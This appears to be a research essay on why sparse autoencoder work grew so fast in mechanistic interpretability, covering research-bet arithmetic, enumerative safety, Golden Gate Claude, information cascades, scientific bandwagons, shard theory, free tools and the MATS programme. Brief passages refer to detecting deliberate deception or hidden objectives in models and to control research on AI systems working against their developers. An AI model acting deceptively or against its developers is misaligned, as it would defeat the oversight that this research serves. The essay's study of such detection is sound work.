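A trial that takes 5 researcher-years yields an average net gain of 15, even though nine out of ten such trials fail. A trial that takes 20 breaks even, and above 20 the field would do better to spend the time on other work. In a field of 100 people, a one-year trial could therefore occupy up to 20 of them, while one that occupied 60 would lose 40 researcher-years on average. These figures assume that researchers stop if the trial fails. If they go on to full development regardless, the average loss is the original 70 plus the time spent on the trial.

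A larger gain raises the limit. If success were worth 3,000 researcher-years, the trial would be worth up to 290, which is more than the whole field can supply in a year. Someone who thought SAEs might make models transparent could have reasoned this way. But other agendas may offer equally large gains at similar odds, and the people on the trial could be working on those. Suppose the field has ten such ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of working, and ten people are enough to give any of them a fair trial. If the 100 researchers try all ten, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If 60 of them work on one idea and the other 40 try four more, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. To make up the difference, the 50 extra people on the first idea would have to raise its chance of success from 10% to about 47%.

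A small chance of a large gain can justify trying a research agenda without justifying having most of the field work on it. The argument for spreading researchers across agendas is weaker if few other ideas are as promising. Much of the disagreement between Ngo and Charbel-Raphaël was about this, as Charbel-Raphaël thought several other lines of work would do more for safety. A cautious person can also leave the bet to others. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, says that it may be reasonable to worry about over-investing in interpretability, but that anyone who takes this position should hope someone else takes the opposite one.

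Real trials can also give the wrong answer. Let s be the chance that a method that works passes the trial, and q the chance that a useless one does. With the original gain of 300, the value of the trial is then:

0.1 × s × 200 − 0.9 × q × 100 − c = 20s − 90q − c

| Trial | Cost c | Working method passes (s) | Useless method passes (q) | Average value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect test | 5 | 100% | 0% | 15 |
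| Too small to detect success | 2 | 5% | 0% | −1 |
| Larger, with a strict test | 10 | 90% | 0% | 8 |
| Larger, with a lenient test | 10 | 90% | 20% | −10 |

The small trial uses few resources but wastes them, because it almost always misses a method that works. This is the argument for exploring at scale, and the attempts by Charbel-Raphaël's friends may be an example of such a miss, if they failed for lack of computing power. The lenient test does more damage. If it lets through a fifth of useless methods, an average gain of 8 researcher-years becomes a loss of 10, because researchers fully develop those methods and get nothing from them.

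### Whether anyone was ready to stop

The early tests of SAEs were more lenient than strict. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by researchers who had wanted SAEs to succeed, says that promising results repeatedly misled them at first. Each time they looked hard for a strong baseline, the improvement disappeared. A less careful team would have recorded a success and continued the work.

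There was also little evidence against continuing. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* listed three practical tasks on which SAEs had shown encouraging results: removing bias from a classifier, identifying misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and preventing a language model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns. Each study examined a single example in detail, and the baselines varied in rigour. The paper also noted surprisingly few negative results. The main scaling projects had therefore come before any detailed test that SAEs could have failed.

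Nanda's team eventually set itself such a test. Smith and colleagues wanted a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful requests. They would have taken it as a good sign if an SAE had won, or had come close while doing the job in a different way. After the SAEs clearly lost to linear probes, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. It called this result disheartening but insufficient on its own, and also took account of negative results from other groups.

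A reasonable bet should end this way, but this one ended late, after the team had already built the Gemma Scope suite of SAEs. Some of that work was unavoidable, because the test needed SAEs for a fairly capable model. But the team got its most reliable results from a single layer of one model. It had built the rest of the suite partly for researchers elsewhere to use, which may have been worthwhile but wasn't necessary to find out whether SAEs could detect harmful requests.

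The bet therefore explains the start of the growth better than its extent. The surprising results of 2023 gave several teams good reason to try the method on larger models, but much less reason for so many people to make the same bet before anyone had checked it. Nanda thinks the field concentrated too much on SAEs even if the only aim was to discover unexpected concepts, which is what SAEs have done best.

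### The streetlight objection

Critics of interpretability complain that alignment researchers may be choosing problems because they give quick feedback, and neglecting harder problems that matter more.

SAE research fits the complaint in one respect. Its quickest feedback was on reconstruction, which newer designs kept improving, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. SAEs did worse on more relevant tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them, although synthetic data may differ from real activations in ways that matter. Work can also stay tractable after the reasons for doing it have weakened. Nanda said some people were still studying how models solve small algorithmic tasks,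 a topic that had been popular three years earlier but that he no longer found very productive.

The usual reply is that work without feedback may go nowhere. A researcher who picks the most important problem but cannot notice mistakes can spend years on a wrong idea. Careful planning does not remove this risk. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob objected to a call for end-to-end plans covering everything from alignment to what follows it. Nobody knows what highly capable AI will look like or where the hard parts of checking its intentions will lie, so he thought extensive plans could produce their own streetlight effect.

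The reply is sound, but it supports choosing problems with feedback in general, and SAEs were never the only such problem. Problems with quick feedback can also bear on safety. In a project Nanda supervised, researchers taught a model to play the game Taboo, giving clues to a secret word that never appeared in its training examples. They tried to discover the word with several techniques, including SAEs and methods that only involve questioning the model. Many of these worked a decent fraction of the time, and Nanda said others could do similar research without major resources.

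Some researchers answer that SAEs need time, since a method that loses to probes today may match them in a year and beat them in two. Nanda accepted that this could happen but called the claim close to unfalsifiable. He expects a method that will be useful in two years to be good for something already, and finds it somewhat concerning when a method keeps losing to simple baselines.

Tractability is good evidence that an agenda will produce papers, but only weak evidence that the papers will help. An SAE project yields a measurable result whether or not the SAE is useful, so a useless method could produce many papers almost as easily as a useful one. Researchers who get feedback have a better chance of reaching something useful than those who get none, because they can correct some of their mistakes, but they correct only the mistakes that their measurements reveal.

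## The view that a good story and well-known advocates drove the growth

Tractability cannot explain why so many people chose sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in particular, because linear probes take less compute to train and give feedback just as quickly. Early in his interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda called probes a "really boring technique" that works. Some of the best-known people in the field presented SAEs as part of an exciting story about reading the minds of machines. On this view, newcomers started working on SAEs because of the story and the people telling it, and would have done so even if SAEs had been much less useful.

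### Opening the black box

The story starts with the fact that nobody can write a program by hand that translates text as well as a trained neural network, so the network must contain a method that no programmer knows. Chris Olah, who led the early work on mechanistic interpretability and co-founded Anthropic, described this in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* and said that how models do such things was the question "crying out to be answered".

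In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) compared earlier studies of neurons and their connections to the anatomy of tiny veins, and asked whether networks also have larger structures, like a heart or a respiratory system. If the same features turned up in many networks, researchers might be able to organize them into something like a periodic table and reuse it on each new model. Most of his examples came from image models. In language models, superposition hid any such structure, so researchers would have to separate the overlapping features before they could look for it. Anyone who trained a better SAE could therefore feel that they were helping to found a new science.

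Part of the story's appeal was the prospect of safety. Developers want to know that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, but they can test only a tiny share of its possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens. A model has far fewer features. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which other AI systems could help to label. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a complete list of features would let researchers make claims about everything a model might do, including things nobody had thought to test. If every computation were built from known features, researchers could check whether any combination of them produced deception.

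This hope is called enumerative safety. Olah described the idea as "vague, highly speculative" and said his team's plan had a significant chance of failing. He wrote this in May 2023, so the story was already circulating when Anthropic published its first SAE paper five months later.

Charbel-Raphaël thought enumerative safety was doomed. If researchers find a feature that responds to guns, they can't tell from the feature alone whether the model is dangerous or can just recognise a dangerous gun. He also argued that a model's worrying properties are high-level abilities made up of harmless parts. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, probably draws on features for the date, its location and what its users need, and removing them would make the model less useful. Researchers had already tried labelling every neuron in image models automatically, and he saw no sign that this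 had changed how anyone made those models safer.

The plan also needs a stronger assumption than the evidence supports. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that networks represent some concepts as directions, and there is a lot of evidence for it. The strong claim is that everything a network computes consists of such directions. A list of directions that each have a clear meaning can be complete only if the strong claim is true. A network might encode how a knight moves in chess without having a direction for the rule, because the information could be spread across many small calculations.

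A longer list may not bring more understanding either. The same essay describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough SAE could learn a separate direction for each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square", instead of the six directions the model uses. With ten colours and ten shapes, it could list 100 combinations where the model uses 20 directions, which would be a longer but worse description of the model.

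The essay's author worked on SAEs and did not think their usefulness depended on the strong claim, but warned that people can easily believe that claim without noticing, even if they would not defend it once it was spelled out. Researchers who rated each direction by how well its meaning could be read from the text that activated it were already assuming much of what they hoped to show. A story can spread this way without anyone arguing for it. By then, according to the essay, the search for features had quickly become the dominant approach in mechanistic interpretability and was taking up much of the field's talent and resources.

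### The attraction of beauty

Olah was open about finding the work beautiful. Many people complain that deep learning is scientifically boring because adding layers and data works better than clever ideas. Olah replied that simple training rules produce rich structure inside networks, much as evolution does in nature, and that this structure would be worth studying even if safety were less urgent. He also thought researchers in such a young field would discover more by following their tastes, including their aesthetic ones, than by working backwards from safety goals. Charbel-Raphaël compared this part of the essay to a hymn and found little in it beyond a hope for lucky discoveries.

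In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, used an old distinction between "neats", who want AI systems with a clear logical structure, and "scruffies", who accept messy systems that work. He argued that mechanistic interpretability attracts neats because it promises a complete account of a network's parts, even though it has little plausible research upside. He doubted that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, which takes up terabytes, into a paragraph without losing the rare cases in which the danger often lies.

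His best evidence is that the enthusiasm survived disappointments with earlier techniques. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision, looked convincing, but researchers found that some barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random numbers. Others found a neuron in Google's BERT model that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different dataset. If people had been responding only to results, these failures should have made them more cautious about the next attractive picture.

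Another explanation for this history is that early techniques often fail, and researchers may reasonably keep trying new ones on an important problem. Hendrycks also had a stake in the dispute. He favoured representation engineering, an approach his group had helped develop that looks for patterns across many neurons at once. A taste for beauty may explain who was drawn to interpretability, but it doesn't explain why their number rose so quickly in 2024. Olah had been publishing beautiful pictures of image models for years before SAEs became popular, and neats would have found them just as attractive in 2020.

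### Olah, Nanda and Amodei

Much of Olah's early influence came through *Distill*, an online journal he co-founded that published machine learning research with interactive diagrams and unusually clear explanations. In 2020 it began publishing a series by Olah and his colleagues on circuits in image models. *Distill* stopped publishing regularly in 2021, but Olah's team at Anthropic kept its style on their own website. Charbel-Raphaël remained hesitant to bet on Olah's approach but wrote that the *Distill* papers were always a great pleasure to read.

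People in AI safety paid attention to Chris Olah well before mechanistic interpretability grew rapidly. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) set out his thinking for readers of the Alignment Forum, and the site's editors featured the post. His work later drew in Nanda, among others, but around 2020 only a handful of people worked on mechanistic interpretability. An admired leader with an attractive story was evidently not enough to produce rapid growth.

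Nanda reached more newcomers by writing tutorials, giving talks and mentoring many young researchers, some of them through a fellowship programme. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who blogs as agarriga, attributed much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". This is the most direct testimony that an advocate drove the boom, but Garriga-Alonso also wrote that he had not followed the hype at its peak in 2024. We also can't separate the effect of charisma from that of mentoring based on his remark, since a less charismatic supervisor with the same number of students might have produced nearly as many SAE papers.

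Nanda's behaviour only partly fits the theory. He was enthusiastic about SAEs, but in December 2024, towards the end of what he later called a craze, he gave a workshop talk billed as an assessment of how well they worked and their biggest problems (Nanda (2024), *Sparse Autoencoders*). When his team published its negative results in March 2025, he made the post slightly provocative to encourage the field to move on. He evidently believed that a prominent researcher could influence what others worked on, and he used that influence against the method too.

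Amodei joined the public campaign too late to explain the boom. He published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, a month after Nanda's post. The essay compared interpretability to an MRI scanner for AI. Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He called it an ideal time to join the field and invited neuroscientists in particular, because data is much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain.

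Amodei based his optimism about interpretability partly on Anthropic's contest to find a hidden problem in a model, but he acknowledged that a gap remained between theory and practical value. Hendrycks complained that the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied grant-makers, rather than the field's track record, were determining how much attention interpretability received. Amodei's essay shows that Anthropic's leaders were trying to recruit people, but it doesn't show how many joined.

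### Golden Gate Claude as publicity

SAEs reached their largest audience through a humorous demonstration. For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that constantly mentioned the bridge. When asked for a spaghetti and meatballs recipe, it listed a Golden Gate Bridge and a mile of Pacific beach among the ingredients. Users shared their conversations widely, and Nanda recommended a blog post that collected the best ones. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, assumed that many people who had never heard the term "sparse autoencoder" knew the technique from this demonstration.

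There seems to be no survey of what those people concluded. The demonstration was good evidence that Anthropic had found a direction that strongly affected what Claude wrote about. It did not show that researchers could do the same for any concept, or that they needed an SAE to do it, though viewers could easily have concluded both. Nanda warned against the first conclusion.

An earlier experiment shows why the second conclusion was wrong. In May 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues made GPT-2-XL, a small OpenAI model, steer its conversations towards weddings. Without using an SAE, they ran the model on two sentences, one about constantly discussing weddings and one saying the opposite, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference back in while the model wrote. The Golden Gate Bridge is a concept anyone could have named in advance, so Golden Gate Claude did not depend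 on an SAE's ability to find unexpected concepts. To show what SAEs added, Anthropic would have had to compare it with a version made by the simpler method.

The demonstration also came late to have caused the growth. By then, the Anthropic and OpenAI teams had trained their largest dictionaries or were close to finishing them, and Anthropic had expanded its interpretability team. The demonstration could still have affected which project a student chose that summer. A year later, Amodei called it the most memorable use of the method.

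### When the story outran the results

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT who had long criticised interpretability research for lacking practical tests, tried to measure the gap between expectations and results. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out 16 days later, he judged that it had fulfilled three of the ten. For example, it had found features related to safety but had not used them to remove a harmful behaviour more effectively than existing methods.

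Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each achievement to which he had assigned probability p, and −p for each one it missed. It scored −0.74. Since every item subtracts p and each achievement adds 1, the total is the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities:

3 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) = −0.74

Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74, so he had expected between three and four achievements and got three, a small shortfall that could easily be chance. His more serious objection was that Anthropic had shown edits that worked, but had not chosen a set of edits in advance and compared SAEs with other ways of making them. He called the experiments brilliant but thought the company was overselling them, and he began to suspect it of "safety washing", or using safety research to improve its image.

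Casper also blamed this style of presentation for misunderstandings outside the field. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had told governments that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem, and used this claim to argue that open-source models were safe. No interpretability team had shown anything close to this. The claim predates *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Golden Gate Claude, since Casper was already complaining about it on the day the paper appeared.

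People disagree about how much blame Anthropic deserves. Nanda thought that a16z was lying to governments, and rejected the idea that Anthropic's publicity had misled the firm. a16z invests in AI companies and opposes regulating them, so it had its own reasons to declare the problem solved. Casper conceded that Olah's team had been good at listing what remained to be done, but thought researchers should write defensively when others might exaggerate their claims. The episode shows that people who stood to benefit from the story could repeat it without its qualifications. It is much weaker evidence about why researchers joined, since most of them knew that nobody had solved interpretability.

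Anthropic's defenders can point to many qualifications, including those in *Scaling Monosemanticity* itself. Even for a general audience, Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* stated only that people could work out what models are thinking "to some limited degree". Careful outside readers could get the right impression. An analysis by Ryzhenkov and Volkov for Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, called the results "early but promising".

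But the qualifications often came with a more exciting message. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which announced the 2023 results, described uninterpretable neurons as a serious roadblock "until now". Olah told the *New York Times* in May 2024 that many challenges remained, but that the scariest one no longer looked like a roadblock. Both statements were consistent with the papers, but a hurried reader would probably remember that the roadblock was gone. The technical writing also caused some confusion. Olah acknowledged in *What is a Linear Representation?* that his team had sometimes been unclear about what it meant by representing concepts as directions.

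One of Casper's readers defended the publicity, arguing that eye-catching results were important for building excitement about interpretability. If that worked, the excitement would have come from a few striking examples, which Anthropic could have found whether or not SAEs outperformed simpler methods.

### How sensible people can copy a mistake

A story can also spread because people treat each other's interest as evidence. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of fads in which everyone behaves rationally and the crowd still often makes the wrong choice. In what they called an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves.

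Suppose one of two agendas, A and B, is better, and at first each is equally likely to be the better one. Researchers choose between them one at a time. Each sees what earlier researchers chose, but not why, and has a private signal, such as an impression from a small experiment, that is right two-thirds of the time. When the evidence is evenly balanced, researchers follow their own signal.

A signal for A is twice as likely when A is better as when B is better, so it doubles the odds that A is better. The first researcher follows her signal, so her choice reveals it. The second researcher also follows his own signal, even when it differs from hers and the two cancel out, so his choice reveals his signal too.

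If the first two researchers both chose A, the third starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A. Even if her own signal favours B, the odds only fall to 2 to 1, so she still chooses A. The fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice, because she would have made it whatever her signal was. He is therefore in the same position as she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third and fourth researchers are in the same position as the first two were.

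Now suppose that A really is better. Each pair of researchers has three possible outcomes:

both choose A: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

both choose B: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

they choose differently: 4/9

Let W be the chance that the crowd eventually settles on B. It can do so with this pair, or the pair can split and leave the next one to start again:

W = 1/9 + (4/9)W

This gives (5/9)W = 1/9, so W = 1/5, meaning the crowd settles on the wrong agenda 20% of the time. One person working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so copying helps a little. But if 101 researchers shared their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. The crowd has usually settled by the time six people have chosen, because the chance that the first three pairs all split is (4/9)³, or about 9%. In the original model, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which raises the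 error rate to 2/7, or about 29%.

Well-known advocates can make the result worse. Suppose everyone knows that the first researcher is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the others. Her choice of A puts the odds at 7 to 3 in its favour. If a second researcher's signal favours B, it halves those odds to 7 to 6. A is still more likely, so he copies her, and so does everyone else. Because they all defer to her, nobody else's information affects the outcome, and the crowd is wrong whenever she is, which is 30% of the time instead of 20%.

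Unlike the researchers in the model, real researchers can read the reasons for others' choices, run their own experiments, and change their minds. An SAE paper that reports a failed comparison gives everyone information they couldn't get from seeing others' choices alone. But real researchers who read the same posts and saw the same demonstration don't have independent signals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in the model. A popular topic also has more collaborators and jobs, which can make joining worthwhile even for someone who doubts the method.

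The model also predicts that a cascade is fragile. After two researchers choose A, the odds in favor of A are 4 to 1, and they stay there however many others copy the choice. If someone then publishes evidence against A that is only as reliable as one private signal, the odds fall to 2 to 1. The next researcher whose private signal favors B then has evenly balanced evidence and follows that signal, so automatic copying stops.

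Something like this may have happened in 2025. Garriga-Alonso thought the turning point came when Google DeepMind's team announced its disappointment, after which people told him that SAEs don't work and implied that he should study something else. He considered this an overcorrection, which would fit people copying each other's rejection of SAEs. The number of SAE papers does not show a collapse, although papers come out some time after researchers choose their topics. Confirming that copying mattered would require asking researchers what they privately believed when they chose the topic, and there seems to be no such study for SAEs.

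### Bandwagons in cancer research and information theory

Sociologists have studied the same pattern in other sciences. In a 1988 article, Joan Fujimura used the term "scientific bandwagon" to describe how cancer researchers in the 1980s rapidly committed money, laboratories and careers to an approach based on oncogenes, normal genes that can help cause cancer when altered. Researchers from different fields could take up the theory because it came with standard techniques for cutting and copying DNA, which gave them projects they could complete. Funding agencies then paid for more of the work, and more laboratories learned the techniques.

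The oncogene theory offered a unified account of cancer, a frightening disease, much as superposition offered a unified account of uninterpretable neurons. But in Fujimura's explanation, the theory spread together with tools that worked in many laboratories, and without them it might have remained an interesting idea. A bandwagon can also form around good science. Oncogene research later contributed to successful drugs, such as imatinib for a form of leukaemia. Most laboratories joined long before anyone had developed those drugs, so the speed at which they joined was poor evidence for or against the value of the research.

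Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 as a mathematical account of communication, and within a few years people were applying it to psychology, economics and many other subjects. In a 1956 editorial, he warned that it had become "something of a scientific bandwagon" and that its importance might have swollen beyond its actual accomplishments. He believed that some of the new applications would prove useful, but only after slow work on hypotheses and experiments, and he asked his own field to publish fewer and better papers. Information theory was sound and remains central to communications engineering, but it had drawn people to apply it in fields where nobody had yet shown that it worked.

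Shannon's example is also relevant to the defence that Anthropic stated its limits. Even when the most respected person in a field is completely open about what it has not achieved, newcomers may join because of what they hope it will achieve.

### Shard theory, a story that did not take off

If a good story and well-known advocates were enough, other alignment agendas that had both should have grown in the same way. A useful comparison is shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in 2022. They proposed that training by reward builds up many "shards" in a person or an AI system, rather than a single goal, and that each shard influences decisions in situations like those in which it formed. For example, a child who has eaten a lot of sweets might develop a shard that becomes active when sweets are nearby.

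The story was appealing because it offered an account of human values and a reason for hope. If people come to care about things through a fairly simple learning process, developers might be able to give AI systems good values in a similar way, without writing them all down. Turner was already well known on the forums for his mathematical work on why AI systems might seek power. He and Pope attracted readers, critics and a group of younger researchers whom Turner mentored.

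For a while the theory also produced experiments. In 2023 Turner's group studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. They identified parts of the network that tracked the cheese and redirected the simulated mouse by changing them. Charbel-Raphaël, who dismissed most uses of interpretability, called this technique promising. Researchers from the same circle produced the wedding experiment with GPT-2-XL a few weeks later.

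Shard theory stayed much smaller than the SAE agenda. It remained mainly a series of forum posts and a few teams of mentees, with no known equivalent of Anthropic's or OpenAI's large SAE projects. There is no good count of how many people worked on it. By 2024 its most active line of research was steering models by adding directions to their activations. Other groups adopted this method without needing to accept the theory. Turner moved on to steering and other training methods.

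It is harder to establish why shard theory stalled, because nobody seems to have studied the question. One likely reason is that its central claim came with no number for researchers to improve. They could argue about whether a behaviour came from one shard or several, but they had no agreed way of counting shards. The part of the theory that did spread came with an experiment that newcomers could run in an afternoon.

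The comparison is imperfect because Turner and Pope were less famous than Olah and had no company behind them, and a larger audience might have kept the theory going for longer. But the comparison fits the slow growth of interpretability around 2020, when few people joined even though Olah already had his story and reputation. The story and its advocates probably did much to steer people towards SAEs and away from equally tractable work on probes, but they could do so on a large scale only once newcomers had something to download, train and measure.

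## The view that free tools and training programmes drove the growth

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers released four free tools that made it much easier to study the inside of a language model: TransformerLens, SAELens, Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope. Over the same period, training programmes brought in newcomers who had a few months to produce a result. On this view, many of them worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because an SAE project was easy to start and likely to be finished on time, and they would have done the same even if SAEs had been useless.

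### Four free tools

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after he left Anthropic and found the public software for interpretability frustrating. Ordinary software for running language models is designed to return predictions, and different models store their internal parts under different names, so researchers had to write new code for each model. TransformerLens loads dozens of open models in a common format. It saves a model's activations with one command and lets the user change any of them partway through a run. Edits like the one that copied strengths from the Vanessa sentence into the Bob sentence could then be written in a few lines of code.

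A student can train a linear probe as easily as an SAE on the activations TransformerLens saves, so the tool gave SAEs no particular advantage. The other three tools mainly helped people who wanted to use SAEs.

SAELens started as code that Joseph Bloom wrote in the winter of 2023–24, when he was a scholar in the MATS fellowship programme, mentored by Nanda. It trains SAEs and loads ones that other people have trained. Without it, a newcomer had to write a program that could feed millions of activations to an SAE, then work out why many of the latents had stopped activating. In February 2024 Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, so that people could skip the training.

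Neuronpedia meant that researchers didn't have to build their own viewer. Johnny Lin launched the website in 2023 as a game in which visitors guessed what neurons did, and its focus moved to SAEs in early 2024. Each latent has a page with the texts that activate it most strongly and a description written by a language model. Visitors can type in a sentence and see which latents respond, without writing code. Bloom later worked at Decode Research, an interpretability tools organisation co-founded by a scholar from the programme, according to MATS.

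Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024. It removed the cost of training SAEs on a fairly capable model, which Nanda put at about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly the computing power used for GPT-3. A rough calculation shows what this would have cost an outsider. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Assume that a rented chip performs 1.25 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour:

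3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 hours, or $1.4 million

At the lower published figure, a fifth of GPT-3's computing power, the computing would still cost about $280,000. Storing 20 petabytes at an assumed $20 per terabyte would add $400,000 a month. MATS (2026) gives its autumn fellows $8,000 a month for computing, or about $18,000 over ten weeks. Divided evenly among 400 SAEs, the computing cost is $700 to $3,500 each, so a fellow could have afforded to train a few, but not enough to compare many layers and dictionary sizes.

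These tools made SAE projects about as easy as projects on probes, which had never needed a large free suite, so ease doesn't explain why newcomers preferred SAEs. But Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope also gave newcomers millions of directions that nobody had examined, which probes could not. Training a probe answers one question, whereas a student browsing a dictionary may find something surprising within an hour.

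The tools came too late to explain the start of the growth. Anthropic had expanded its interpretability team during 2023, before SAELens existed, and the Anthropic and OpenAI teams trained their large dictionaries with their own code. Yun and colleagues had built a website for browsing the results from their BERT dictionary in 2021, but that was not enough to start the growth. The tools are a more plausible explanation for the later spread to universities and independent researchers. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes about three times as many SAE studies from 2025, when all four tools were available, as from 2024. There seems to be no count of how many of those studies depended on the tools.

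### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described a similar pattern in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example was neural networks. Researchers knew the basic methods for training them by the 1980s, but the computers of the time were poorly suited to the work, and AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to symbolic reasoning. Neural networks took off only after researchers began training them on graphics chips, which were developed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did comparable work on a few machines with graphics chips.

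SAEs partly fit this description. Anthropic's team preferred them to stronger iterative methods partly because they run quickly on very large datasets, and an SAE's one-step encoder is well suited to graphics chips. The free tools increased this advantage. A researcher who wanted to try another way of decomposing activations had to write their own training code and viewer, and readers would compare the results with those from a polished public suite.

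The comparison has limits. The makers of graphics chips weren't trying to help neural networks, so the match was largely luck. After the encouraging results of 2023, Bloom and Nanda's team built tools for SAEs because they thought SAEs were promising. The tools were therefore partly an effect of the agenda's growth and partly a response to its results. In Hooker's example, unsuitable hardware had also delayed a good idea for decades, so an idea that wins the lottery may still deserve its success. But an outsider can't tell from its popularity how the ideas that lacked good tools would have done with them.

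### What a newcomer can finish in ten weeks

MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, brings most of its scholars to Berkeley to do research under a mentor for about ten weeks. In winter 2023–24 each scholar had to submit a research plan halfway through and give a ten-minute talk at the end. Many reused parts of the plan in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, for money to continue. Of the 42 who applied, 30 succeeded. A scholar who was still looking for the right question after five weeks would have found it hard to write a convincing application.

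Scholars also wanted publications. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who worked on the programme, reported that 75% of the summer 2023 scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment when they finished. The programme did help scholars publish. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research during or after their time there, most often as a post on LessWrong. 78% said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

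A good project for a training programme is cheap, has a clear end, and gives the scholar something to write up even if the main idea fails. SAE projects met these conditions once the tools existed. A scholar could download a dictionary on the first day, use it to study one behaviour of one model, and report whichever latents they found.

Mentors had a large say in the choice of topic. Rocket and colleagues found that about a quarter of the summer 2023 scholars had complete control over their research direction, another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were somewhere in between.

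A mentor could also shape interests before the research began. Nanda asked applicants for winter 2023–24 to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress. He then admitted 30 people to an online course of about a month, with lectures on SAEs and a reading group on Anthropic's recent *Towards Monosemanticity*. Ten of the 30 went on to the main programme, where they made up about a sixth of the cohort. The course also included a discussion called "Is Mech Interp Useful?", but people who finished it knew how to do one kind of research much better than any other. When MATS asked scholars to rate their technical skills, it gave the ability to use TransformerLens as its example of a relevant skill for mechanistic interpretability.

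After the same winter MATS programme, far fewer mentors reported that it had advanced their own agendas than had expected it to. The organisers thought first-time mentors had hoped for more than newcomers could do in ten weeks. One cohort can therefore add only a limited amount of research, although scholars who stay in the field can contribute for years.

### Lists of open problems

In December 2022 Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts from which newcomers without a mentor could choose a project. The posts graded problems by difficulty and marked some as suitable for beginners. They covered small language models, algorithmic tasks, superposition, training and other subjects. With the list, TransformerLens and Nanda's tutorials, a student with no contacts in the field could start an experiment within a week.

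Beginners usually can't tell which questions are both open and feasible, and money cannot easily solve that problem. This list gave them questions that an experienced researcher had already judged to be both. Few other alignment agendas had anything comparable at the time. But the list appeared before the first full SAE papers, and superposition was only one of its subjects. It probably helped mechanistic interpretability as a whole to recruit people, who were then available when SAEs became popular.

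Later lists could also point people towards weaknesses in existing methods, such as the shortage of fair comparisons that Sharkey and colleagues described in 2025.

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël argued that too many beginners were choosing interpretability, based on the same figures on junior researchers' projects that influenced Ngo. MATS projects looked less concentrated on interpretability that summer. According to Rocket and colleagues, a fifth of the programme's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved either evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

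### MATS from 2023 to 2026

The next MATS cohort, in winter 2023–24, had 63 scholars, and 52% of their presentations featured interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability alone accounted for 37% of presentations, nearly twice its share of projects the previous summer. This was the first cohort after *Towards Monosemanticity* was published, so the programme may have been responding to excitement that started elsewhere.

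The organisers estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, and warned that a programme with some 60 scholars could unintentionally steer it by supporting too many mentors with the same style of research. They concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented, and planned to reduce its share and give more places to evaluations, scalable oversight and control. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check, and control is research on how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be working against their developers.

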